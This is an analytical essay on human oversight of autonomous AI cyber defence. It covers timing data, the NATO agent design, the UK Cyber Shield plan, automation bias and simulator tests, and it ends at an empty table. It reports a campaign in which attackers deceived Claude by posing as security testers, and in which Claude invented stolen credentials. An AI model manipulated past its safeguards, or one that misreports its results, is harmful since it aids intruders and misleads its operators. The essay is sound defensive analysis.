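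The article cites the Zero Day Clock to show how fast attackers have become. This industry tracker measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it, which fell to a month in 2025 and to a day in 2026. These figures are a strong argument for patching faster, but weaker evidence on whether a supervisor can spare five minutes during an attack, because they measure how soon attackers begin to exploit a flaw, not how fast they then move through a network. Martin also reported in September 2026 that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

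The article suggests that organisations either slow the system down or narrow its scope until a person can properly review its actions, or else admit that it acts autonomously and design the controls and accountability to match. Narrowing the scope is feasible when the software only isolates office laptops. When an attack finishes before anyone can review the response, the organisation has to rely on the limits it set beforehand.

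## The case for acting alone within limits set in advance

Supporters of human-off-the-loop operation argue that people can control a system without being present when it acts, through the limits they set beforehand.

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on military AI, accepts a version of this argument. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, but people can provide this either by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operational parameters. Constant supervision, it says, may be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". In its example, a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons may need defences that open fire faster than a person could react.

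The same officials rejected weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement, and wrote that the UK did not intend to develop them. The two positions are consistent only because the ministry counts setting the parameters as involvement. Anyone who thinks that control requires a person present at the time will object that the ministry has defined involvement to suit its conclusion.

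However, the ministry's default was for people and machines to work as a team, so the policy does not endorse autonomy in general. The official responsible for a system was to accept it only if satisfied that they could exercise control in proportion to the risks.

Limits are also unusually easy to set in advance for missile defence. Very few harmless objects fly at a warship at more than five times the speed of sound, so officers can write a narrow rule about what to shoot. It is harder to write such a rule for an office network, where an intruder with a stolen password looks like an employee. The ministry's example is therefore better evidence for the general principle of setting limits in advance than for applying it there.

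### A defender that lives on the vehicle

Researchers on a NATO project that ran from 2016 to 2020 argued for autonomous cyber defence. They designed an autonomous intelligent cyber-defence agent, software that runs on the machine it protects and usually responds to intrusions without human involvement. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) explains why they thought a remote security team would not be enough.

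An unmanned supply vehicle would normally send sensor data to a distant centre, where analysts would spot malware and remove it remotely. Kott expects sophisticated malware to start by cutting or faking that connection. If the connection is cut, the analysts cannot monitor the vehicle. A faked connection may be worse, because the vehicle could still appear healthy to them. Nobody on board can take over. Even with a good connection, an attacker who seizes the controls of a fast-moving vehicle may leave only seconds to respond. Kott also doubts there will ever be enough experts to watch over every such machine.

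Sometimes the defenders cut the connection themselves to keep radio silence. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, report on a workshop that the NATO group held in Prague, where three contributors proposed sorting an agent's actions beforehand by how much contact each one needs:

- The agent performs reflexes immediately, perhaps without reporting them, and the operator cannot override them.
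- It runs prepared routines when ordered to. If no order arrives, it follows a default that the operator already knows.
- Some decisions need outside information, such as satellite data for hitting a target beyond the horizon. These have no default, so the agent waits.
- It hands over tasks that it cannot do to another agent or a person.

An operator who has lost contact with the agent would then still know roughly what it was doing. The contributors called the model behind this scheme the most controversial part of their plan. The model is adapted from an account of how pilots ration their attention, and the comparison between software and a pilot is only an analogy.

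The NATO design gives the agent five functions. On the supply vehicle, they might work like this:

1. Sensing and world state identification: the agent collects data from the vehicle and from itself, and notices that the steering computer is obeying commands that nobody sent.
2. Planning and action selection: it drafts several responses, such as restarting the steering software or stopping the vehicle. A selector then removes steps that conflict with the agent's goals or constraints and adds precautions, such as slowing down first.
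3. Collaboration and negotiation: if it cannot reach a conclusion alone, it consults other agents or a command centre. It may have to skip this, because messages could reveal it to the malware.
4. Action execution: it carries out the plan, checks that each step finished and had the intended effect, and adjusts the rest if not.
5. Learning and knowledge improvement: it compares the results with its goals and updates what it knows.

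Human limits apply mainly in the second function, where the selector can reject a plan. Kott also wants rules of engagement that let the agent take destructive actions, such as deleting software, only on the computer where it resides. The fifth function makes it harder to rely on limits set in advance, because the design includes a component that modifies the agent's goals. People would have to keep the limits somewhere the agent's learning could not alter them. One suggestion from the Prague workshop was that any change to the rules should make the agent destroy itself, and perhaps the device too. Destroying the device could endanger people if it were, for example, a vehicle carrying wounded soldiers.

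### Weighing action against inaction

Kott acknowledges that software this complex will sometimes fail, and that the agent might disable the computer it is defending or destroy important data. He calls it "essentially a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw". He says users should weigh the harm the agent might do against the losses they would suffer if it did nothing.

As an invented example, suppose an alert on a factory robot has a one-in-five chance of being a real attack. The attack would cost £500,000. Shutting the robot down would prevent it but cost £20,000 in lost production. Waiting has an expected cost of £100,000, so the agent should shut the robot down, even though four out of five such alerts will be false alarms. If the chance of a real attack is only one in fifty, the expected cost of waiting falls to £10,000 and the agent should leave the robot running.

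The comparison depends on how accurate the estimates are, and the harm an action does varies with circumstances. Stopping the supply vehicle in a depot is a nuisance, but stopping it under fire could kill the people waiting for it. Kott admits that his answer is "not fully comforting". He would keep the remote centre, because he expects a competent one to be more capable than the agent whenever the two can communicate, and he wants a clear procedure for passing control between them.

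### The UK's Cyber Shield

The NCSC hopes to use agents like these to defend a whole country. On 7 July 2026, it set out plans for Cyber Shield, which it is developing with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The programme aims to use frontier AI to "identify, reduce and resolve our national cyber risk" (SecurityWeek, *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge*, 2026).

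The plan borrows from human security teams, in which a red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses and a blue team defends them. Red and blue AI agents would do the same work much faster. The NCSC listed six things this would require:

- AI reliable and explainable enough to use on live systems
- agents that separate organisations control but that can work together securely
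- automated discovery and mitigation of vulnerabilities
- shared detection and containment of intruders
- national scanning for exposed weaknesses
- national mitigation, such as automatically blocking known malicious domains.

The NCSC sees the need as urgent because AI has cut some of an attacker's work from weeks to minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. But the NCSC also wrote in July that it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks, from first intrusion to final damage, on real systems. Cyber Shield is therefore partly preparation for attacks the NCSC expects.

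System owners, government bodies or regulators would set the limits within which the agents work, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* adds that owners would authorise agents to make significant changes in real time. A water company, for example, could decide what an agent may do to its pumping stations. Its regulator might want different limits, and somebody would then have to decide whose applied.

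Blocking a web domain nationwide is simple and easy to undo, but one mistaken entry could cut off a harmless site for the entire country. The Prague workshop's report treats risk as a combination of impact (how much damage an action can do) and reach (how far that damage can extend). By that standard, a modest automated action at national scale may need tighter limits than a drastic one on a single laptop.

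Much of this does not exist yet. National scanning exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, and the NCSC acknowledged that some functions need significant research, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The July plan had no timeline, though in May Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* had reported that the aim was to have the capability working within five years.

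Practitioners mostly welcomed the idea but doubted how well it would be carried out. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks*, quotes Seemant Sehgal of the security company BreachLock, who asks whether automated repair will behave in live infrastructure as it does in controlled tests. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs points out that nearly a third of government IT is outdated, and that an agent cannot fix systems nobody knows exist. He also cites a government-commissioned study which found that equipment connecting office networks to industrial ones often goes unpatched because neither team considers it theirs. This is a serious problem for setting limits in advance, because nobody is responsible for setting them on such equipment.

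Michael Jepson of CybaVerse told Computer Weekly that most organisations suffer breaches through weak passwords and poor configuration, which a search for technical flaws would often miss. Identity abuse was the most common root cause in the Sophos cases, which supports his point. His criticism applies more to the red agents than to the blue ones, though, because a blue agent could still suspend a stolen account.

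These critics work for companies that sell security services, so they have some financial interest in how the money is spent. But the NCSC, in its November 2026 news release *Cyber chief*, similarly blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed to AI that exploits old weaknesses.

### The victims of waiting

The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in 2022 that in some cases "it might be unethical not to use AI". If nobody can act in time, people may suffer because of a decision to forbid the machine from acting.

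Suppose the army has tested a triage system and found that soldiers who follow it save more casualties than soldiers who rely on their own first-aid training. The army still forbids anyone to use it without a medic's approval. On the patrol whose medic is unconscious, a man dies whom the system would have ranked first for treatment. The rule was chosen by officials, not the patrol, and they had months to think about it and knew it would apply to patrols like this one. They seem about as answerable for deaths under the ban as they would be for deaths if they had allowed the system's use.

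Many people would resist this last step because they think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. A casualty whom the system wrongly puts last may have a stronger complaint than one whom nobody could help. This distinction matters less when an institution already has a duty to protect the people concerned. A hospital, for example, could hardly defend itself by saying that it had merely allowed ransomware to reach its patients' records.

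The argument depends on there being no better alternative, such as a night shift that the company could have paid for, and on evidence that the system does better than whatever would happen without it. The ministry saw a strong ethical case for AI that was "demonstrably beneficial", and accepted that using a system may be unethical when its harms outweigh its benefits. There is no such case for an untested triage system, even if the patrol using it is desperate.

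### Situations that nobody foresaw

The main objection to limits set in advance is that the people who set them cannot foresee the situation in which the system will apply them. Suppose a hospital forbids its defensive software to disconnect the server that holds the drug charts. Six months later, the IT department moves the charts to another server and nobody updates the rule. During an attack, the software disconnects the new server, and the wards lose their drug charts even though the software has stayed within its limits.

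A sensible rule can also cause problems when many systems follow it at once. Kott and colleagues describe network gateways that each learn to slow down when traffic from one source suddenly surges. One gateway doing this may stop an attack, but if every gateway does it during an emergency, the network slows down when people need it most.

Supporters can reply that people can set limits without predicting the attack, as long as they know how much damage the system could do. For example, a company might let its software isolate up to twenty office laptops for no more than an hour each. Even if its security team can't foresee the next attack, it knows that a mistake would leave at most twenty people without their laptops for an hour. In its August guidance, the NCSC tells organisations not to rely on the safety features built into an AI model, as Heaton reports, so something outside the model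 would have to enforce those limits.

People can also change the limits later. Kott thinks a supervisor who interrupts the agent during an attack is unlikely to help, and compares her to a passenger who seizes the wheel of a self-driving car after months without practice. He would rather have her study the agent's behaviour over time and then revise its goals and constraints without stopping it. When the agent cannot handle a situation safely, he wants it to contact a person, switch to a fail-safe mode or, in exceptional cases, destroy itself.

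These are good replies for an office network, but each has a drawback. A supervisor can't revise the limits of a vehicle she can't reach, so her correction may not help until the next mission. Tight limits also protect the attacker, because software allowed to isolate only twenty laptops has to leave the twenty-first connected, and an intruder who discovers the cap can plan around it. Kott and colleagues concede that restricting an agent may leave it unable to do its job, although they still treat restriction as the first design decision. Some researchers would postpone restrictions on what an agent learns until it has spent enough time in simulation to find solutions that people would miss.

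Limiting the damage is harder in triage, because any order of treatment puts somebody last. An army could forbid the AI to label a casualty "expectant" (not expected to survive), but the soldiers might then use their last units of blood on a man who would die anyway.

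## Whether a person can step in before the harm is done

Approval and supervision both depend on somebody responding in time, but the deadlines differ. Someone approving an action has to respond before the attack does its damage, while someone supervising has to reverse a mistaken action before that action does harm. Suppose ransomware needs six minutes to encrypt a laptop, and the laptop's owner can manage without it for half an hour. An analyst who responds after ten minutes is too late to approve isolating the laptop, but if the AI has already isolated it by mistake, she still has twenty minutes to reconnect it.

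Security companies regularly publish measurements of how fast attackers move, but they publish much less about how quickly a mistaken defensive action harms the organisation. The evidence is therefore better on whether a person has time to approve an action than on whether a supervisor has time to stop a mistaken one.

### How fast intruders spread

An intruder usually starts with one computer or account and has to reach others to do serious harm. Several companies that investigate break-ins have published figures on how long this takes, mostly for cases from 2025. CrowdStrike (2026) and *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026), a report for the security company ReliaQuest, give "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first system to a second. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives the time until the intruder went after Active Directory. KBI.Media's *Palo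 Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives times to data theft, drawn from more than 750 cases. Huntress measured how long criminals took to hold a victim to ransom.

| Source | Time from first access to | Typical case | Fast cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Reaching a second system | 29 minutes (mean) | 27 seconds (fastest) |
| Feminella and Keyes | Reaching a second system | 34 minutes (mean) | 4 minutes (fastest) |
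| KBI.Media | Stealing data | – | 72 minutes (fastest quarter) |
| Sophos | Going after Active Directory | 3.4 hours (median) | – |
| Huntress | Holding the victim to ransom | 20 hours (mean) | – |

The two breakout figures are means, which a few very slow intrusions can raise, so the median intruder probably took less than half an hour. The 27-second case shows what is possible but is little evidence of what a typical company faces.

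The gap between half an hour and 3.4 hours is smaller than it looks, because reaching any second computer is easier than reaching the service that controls every login. The companies also have different customers, and 84% of the Sophos cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees.

Some attackers are taking longer. The Huntress figure rose from 17 hours to 20 because ransomware groups spent more time looking for valuable data to steal and tried harder to stay hidden. But over the same period, the time the fastest quarter of intruders in Unit 42's data took to reach data theft fell from 285 minutes to 72.

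*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the median time between a break-in and its hand-off to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The time fell because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. This does not mean that the second group did any damage within 22 seconds. Such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

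All these companies sell defence or incident response, and alarming figures help them sell it. Feminella and Keyes, for example, recommend automated containment, which ReliaQuest sells. But Sophos and Huntress have much the same commercial interest and reported slower times, so I don't think the whole set can be dismissed as marketing.

In many intrusions, defenders lost most of their time before they had a decision to make. In the Sophos cases, attackers stole data about 79 hours into the attack, less than two hours before the victim detected the intrusion. In Mandiant's cases, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days. A faster analyst or a more autonomous agent helps only once a sensor has raised an alert, and by then the intruder may be at the last and fastest stage.

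### How fast ransomware encrypts

For ransomware, that last stage is encryption. The most systematic timings are old, from March 2022, when the software company Splunk ran a hundred samples from ten ransomware families on test machines that each held nearly 100,000 files. Splunk's *An Empirically Comparative Analysis of Ransomware Binaries* reports that the samples took between four minutes and three and a half hours to encrypt all the files, with a median of 42 minutes. The families differed greatly, and *Gone in 52 Seconds and 42 Minutes* gives the fastest, LockBit, a median of 5 minutes 50 seconds.

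An analyst who interrupts the encryption partway can save some files, but perhaps not the most important ones. *SAFARI* (2025) ran five well-known kinds of ransomware for ten minutes on isolated machines. LockBit encrypted about 30% of the user's files and WannaCry 12%. LockBit concentrated on the desktop folder, where people keep what they are working on, so its attack would probably hurt a victim more than losing a random 30% of their files.

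Whole attacks, from break-in to encryption, take longer. The fastest that the security company Barracuda saw in 2025 took three hours, according to Black Hat MEA's *A ransomware speed record*. That attack used Akira, which was also the most common ransomware in the Sophos cases. Another company, Halcyon, says Akira's operators usually finish within four hours and sometimes within one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Observe Sub-One-Hour Ransomware Attacks*.

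An alert analyst often has an hour or more to stop an attack before encryption starts, but only minutes to save a particular machine afterwards. She gets that hour only if her sensors detect the intruder's earlier, less conspicuous steps.

### The intrusion that an AI mostly ran

AI might shorten all these times. The best-documented case so far is the campaign that Dotterrer and colleagues cite as evidence that defenders must react at machine speed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes how a group that the company links to the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. People kept the decisions that mattered most to them:

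| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and listed the services running on them | Whether to go on to a real attack |
| Breaking in | Found a flaw, then wrote and tested code to exploit it | Whether to use the code |
| Spreading | Collected passwords and certificates and tested where they worked | Whether to use them, and on which sensitive systems |
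| Stealing data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | What to take |

The operators also had to deceive Claude, which they did by posing as employees of a security firm that was testing its clients' defences.

In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the human operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operators spent five to twenty minutes. Human approval therefore took the attackers little time. They could wait for it because they chose when to read the AI's findings, and nothing got worse while they read. But if a defender delays approval by ten minutes, the intruder has that much longer to act.

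They also had good reason to check, because Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have stolen passwords that did not work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Although the AI performed several operations per second, each stage still lasted hours, so a defender who noticed the reconnaissance would have had time to investigate before the attackers took the data. The AI's speed mostly allowed a few people to attack many organisations at once. However, this is one campaign, and Anthropic could see only the part that ran on Claude. Models have also improved a great deal since September 2025, so the stages would probably be shorter today.

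Attackers can also move quickly without AI. A later report by CrowdStrike (2026), covering the first half of that year, describes a criminal group that tricks employees over the phone. In one case, the group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

### How fast defenders answer

Comparable figures for defenders are harder to find, partly because organisations start and stop timing at different points. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, note that no single standard sets which measures a security operations centre should use. They separate the time to pick up an alert, the time to analyse it and the time to respond.

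*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security managers and practitioners. An alert waited a median of 23 minutes (mean 55) before an analyst picked it up, and a thorough investigation then took a median of about 45 minutes (mean 75). The respondents estimated these times themselves, and Prophet Security, which commissioned the survey, sells AI for investigating alerts, as Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) points out.

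In a user study in *SherAgent* (2026), analysts took 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert, a shorter time than in the survey. The operations centre that supplied the alerts receives hundreds of high-priority ones a day. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours, or more than nine eight-hour shifts. A real alert spends much of its time in a queue, which may explain part of the gap.

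ReliaQuest's *Threat Actors Achieve Lateral Movement in as Little as 4 Minutes* gives the slowest figure, an average containment time of 16 hours without automation, compared with four minutes with the company's AI. ReliaQuest sells that AI, and customers who automate may differ from those who don't in other ways. If 16 hours is even roughly right, though, investigation accounts for only a small part of it. The rest is presumably spent waiting for the right person or for permission, the kind of delay MalwareTech complained about.

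Compared with the attackers' times, these figures suggest that human approval would usually come too late in the final stage of an attack but could come in time at some earlier stages. LockBit would have finished encrypting the first machine about 17 minutes before an analyst picked up the median alert. An analyst who takes 23 minutes to pick up an alert and 45 to investigate it needs 68 minutes, which is too slow for a typical breakout but well within the 3.4 hours that the median intruder in Sophos's data took to go after Active Directory.

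### The chance of a timely override

Comparing typical times hides how much the times vary on both sides. In their framework for authorising autonomous cyber defence, Kang and colleagues propose a better measure called intervention probability, which is the chance that a qualified person overrides the system within a set time, given what the system is doing and when.

As a simple example, suppose that the time an analyst takes to acknowledge an alert follows an exponential distribution with a median of 10 minutes. This means that however long an alert has already waited, it has an even chance of being answered in the next 10 minutes. The probability of a response within *t* minutes is then

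P(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/10)

The unanswered share halves every 10 minutes, so the analyst responds within 30 minutes 87.5% of the time. She responds within 6 minutes, about as long as LockBit needed, 34% of the time, and within 1 minute only 7% of the time. She is therefore a fairly good safeguard against an action that takes 30 minutes to do harm, but almost none against one that takes a minute.

An exponential distribution of response times with the survey's median of 23 minutes would have a mean of 33 minutes, but the survey's mean was 55. Some alerts, or some organisations, evidently wait far longer than this simple model predicts.

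The time of day matters even more. Suppose the analyst responds within 30 minutes to 87.5% of alerts during office hours but only 20% at night and on weekends. If most alerts arrive during office hours, her logs will show that she responds in time to most of them. But Sophos found that intruders launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours, so her chance of responding in time to a ransomware attack is about 28%. An organisation that uses its logs to estimate this probability should therefore weight them by when attacks happen, or run unannounced drills in the middle of the night.

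Acknowledging an alert is only the first step in an override. Kang and colleagues would combine acknowledgement logs with evidence that the override channel works and that someone is on call. That person must also be qualified. On the patrol whose medic is unconscious, the sergeant may acknowledge an alert within seconds, but the probability of a qualified medical override is still zero.

### Whether she makes the right call

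A person who responds in time may still let a mistake through. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated aid recommends or to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event that the gauges clearly showed, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

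Professionals are susceptible too, not just students with little to lose in a simulator. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians six written cases with diagnostic advice from a language model. For one group, all the advice was sound. For the other, it contained deliberate errors in three cases. All the physicians had trained in using AI and were free to ignore its advice. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the group given sound advice and 73.3% in the other. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, accuracy in those cases was about 23 percentage points lower.

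Neither experiment involved security analysts, whose work may make them more suspicious. But an analyst who sees "ransomware detected, server isolated" is in a similar position to those physicians, because the recommendation is plausible and usually right, and checking it takes effort.

Attention also fades when little happens. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments on why radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a watch. He asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. They missed about one in six of these longer jumps during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. A supervisor whose software rarely errs has a similar task, with even fewer events to notice.

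Approving each action keeps her busier, but can also become routine. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) attributes alert fatigue to many alerts, frequent false alarms and time pressure combined. In Prophet's survey, 57% of the teams using AI required a person to review every verdict before closing the alert. Organisations in the survey left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated, so it is doubtful that all those reviews are thorough.

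Programmers who use AI agents give some evidence of how people handle a constant stream of requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks before it runs a command or changes a file, and the company reported in 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so the figure does not prove that users are careless. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another study by the company, found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40% but also interrupted the agent more often. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is what supporters of human-on-the-loop operation would recommend. However, a programmer can usually undo a bad edit and is at the screen when it happens.

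The Cipher Brief article on machine speed presents human review as a dilemma. If reviewers redo the AI's work, there is little point in having the AI, and if they don't, there is little point in having the reviewers. The dilemma is weaker when a reviewer can get information the AI lacks, as the hospital's analyst does by ringing the ward. A reviewer who has only the AI's summary is much more prone to automation bias.

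A supervisor must both respond in time and recognise the mistake, so the share of mistakes she corrects is the product of the two rates. If she responds in time 87.5% of the time and then recognises 60% of the software's mistakes, she corrects only about 52% of them. An organisation can measure her accuracy by occasionally planting a mistaken action and seeing whether she catches it, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. The planted mistakes also give her a reason to stay alert.

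### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft even though trained operators were at the consoles.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border detected a British Tornado returning from a mission. The system classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system. It thought that if this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

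Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers brought to readiness. She had not ordered anyone to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

The crew in the first case had time to intervene but little reason to doubt the machine. The officer in the second did not realise that her order would remove the last barrier to firing. In 2005 the Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's operation was too automatic and that its operators needed more control. In 2016 it warned that people were too slow for cyber defence. These positions are compatible because a mistaken network block can usually be reversed, unlike a missile launch.

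### Which actions leave time

In cyber defence, whether a person can step in within the two deadlines depends on the action. The times below are rough judgements based on the figures above, and an organisation would need to replace them with its own.

| Action | How soon waiting does harm | How soon a mistaken action does harm | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop that is encrypting files | Minutes | Half an hour or more | Reverse it |
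| Suspend an office worker's account | Minutes to hours | About half an hour | Reverse it |
| Suspend the account of a doctor on duty | Minutes to hours | Perhaps a minute | Approve it if the attack is slow, otherwise very little |
| Disconnect the login server | Under an hour to several hours | Almost at once | Approve it if the alert comes early, otherwise very little |
| Patch a known flaw | Hours to months | Almost at once if the patch breaks something | Approve it |
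| Delete files or roll back data | Rarely urgent once the attack is contained | At once, and perhaps permanently | Approve it |

A person can review a patch within the periods that CrowdStrike and Sophos measured, although people often cite patching as proof that approval is too slow. CrowdStrike found that when a working example of an attack was public, 88% of the exploitation it saw came within 48 hours of the example's release. In the Sophos cases, a median of 322 days passed between a vendor's warning or patch and the attack that exploited the flaw. Faster approval of patches would not help where attackers exploit a flaw before any patch exists, which Mandiant now considers routine.

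Actions are difficult to supervise when both deadlines are short, such as suspending the doctor's account during a fast theft of patient records. An analyst cannot approve the suspension in time, and she cannot reliably reverse a mistaken one before the doctor needs a drug chart. The hospital can lengthen one of the deadlines, for example by keeping printed charts on the ward or by letting the software block bulk downloads while leaving the account open. Otherwise, the hospital has to decide beforehand whether the software may suspend such accounts, based on how often it would be wrong.

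## What automated cyber defence gets right and wrong

How often defensive software acts wrongly depends on how rare attacks are, as well as on how good its detector is. Suppose one event in 100,000 on a network is part of an attack. The detector flags 99% of attack events and only 0.1% of harmless ones. Ten million events will include 100 attack events, and the detector will flag 99 of them. It will also flag about 10,000 harmless events, so the share of its alarms that are real is

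99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Perfect detection would hardly help, because it would add only one more true alarm. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise the share of alarms that are real attacks to about 9%. At the original false alarm rate, if a second, equally good detector also flagged the event, the chance of a real attack would rise to about 91%, provided that the two detectors' errors were independent. Often they aren't. For example, a clerk who opens nine hundred patient records at two in the morning may trigger a false alarm in both.

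### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a cheap action. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *C* the cost of acting wrongly and *L* the loss that the action averts if the attack is real. Acting saves *pL* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose acting would avert a loss of £500,000. Isolating a server by mistake costs £20,000, so isolation needs at least a 3.8% chance of a real attack. Throttling the server, which means slowing its traffic, costs only £1,000 if the alarm is false, so it needs 0.2%. The alarm above has a 1% chance of being real, which justifies throttling the server but not isolating it. (The earlier factory robot had a threshold of 4% because that example counted the cost of the shutdown even when the attack was real.)

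Throttling probably wouldn't stop the attack as completely as isolation. But at a 1% chance, it only has to avert about £100,000 of the loss to be worth doing.

The rule can fail badly if the software applies it to each alarm separately. If all 99 true alarms came from one attack, throttling after every alarm would save £500,000 once but cost about £10 million in false alarms. The software therefore has to group alarms into incidents before comparing costs. It also needs a reasonable estimate of *C*, which varies between accounts.

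### Thirteen simulated computers

Most evidence on AI defenders comes from simulators, because nobody can train a defender against live intrusions on a working network. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and gradually favours those that score well.

The best-known tests are the CAGE challenges, competitions that began in 2021 and use an Australian simulator called CybORG. *Ask the Expert* (2026) describes the first two, which simulated a company network of 13 computers for 100 steps at a time. The defender could examine a computer, remove a malicious program, restore the computer from a clean copy or set up decoys. It faced scripted attackers. One headed straight for its target, while another wandered through the network.

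The first challenge offered 54 possible actions. *Ask the Expert* counts 145 in the second, while *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) counts 158 and reports that the winner used only 36. A game of Go opens with 361 possible moves. A real network offers far more options than the challenges or Go. Ten computers, each running ten programs with ten security settings, already give a defender a thousand settings to change.

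By default, the simulated defender in the second challenge also saw everything the attacker did, as Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*. They substituted detection rates they considered realistic, such as 15% when the attacker started a new process, and found that these rates affected the defender's performance. An agent trained with perfect information may fail on a network where it misses most of the attacker's actions.

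In the fourth, more demanding challenge, five defenders each protected part of a larger network for 500 steps while simulated employees tried to work and occasionally fell for phishing emails. The defenders lost points whenever employees could not work or the attacker damaged a service, so a perfect score was zero. The defence systems KEEP (−194) and H-MARL Expert (−130) became the standard comparisons.

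Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reproduced both scores and then tested the defenders against a more aggressive attacker, which had the same actions but took control of computers faster and spent more of its time doing damage. KEEP's score fell to −1,116 and H-MARL's to −843, about six times their usual losses. A good score against the standard attacker is therefore weak evidence of how a defender would handle a different one.

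The scores are also less precise than they look. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and two sets of runs with the same policy in the same scenarios differed by up to 14.9 points. By comparison, fewer than five points separated first and second place on the competition's leaderboard. Only 45.6% of KEEP's decisions to restore a computer were correct by its own criterion. Restoring is one of the most disruptive actions available because it takes the computer out of service for several steps.

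Rice and colleagues also added a scripted supervisor that was given the attacker's location and ordered the defenders to restore the affected computers. If a defender was still busy with an earlier action, the simulator discarded the order without an error message. Only 60.5% of the orders to KEEP and 35.8% of those to H-MARL took effect. When the supervisor waited until the defender was free, about 99% took effect, and scores against the aggressive attacker improved by 173 points for KEEP and 316 for H-MARL. This behaviour is specific to one simulator, but if a real console discarded an analyst's order without telling her, she would believe she had corrected a mistake.

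### Language models that act before they check

Language models can defend a network without special training and explain their choices in words. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested a team of five in the fourth CAGE challenge, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Across several attackers, their average score was −2,547, compared with −493 for a team based on KEEP, and they took about 104 times as long to run. Against one attacker, the language models scored worse than having no defenders.

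The comparison put the language models at a disadvantage, because KEEP had trained for this simulator while the researchers deliberately gave the models no information about the scoring. The researchers also ran only two episodes of each test, and GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models. But some of the errors were basic, and in a separate test with o3-mini, a stronger model, the defender sometimes misread which fellow defender had sent a warning.

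In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested newer models on a more realistic task. Each model played 40 episodes. In each episode, it investigated a simulated incident using logs, alerts and emails, and had 15 steps in which it could isolate a computer, block a web domain or reset a user's account. Meanwhile, a simulated attacker sent a phishing email, used a stolen password, spread through the network and tried to steal data.

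| Model | Episodes in which it contained anything | Episodes with a wrong containment | Containments made after checking trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
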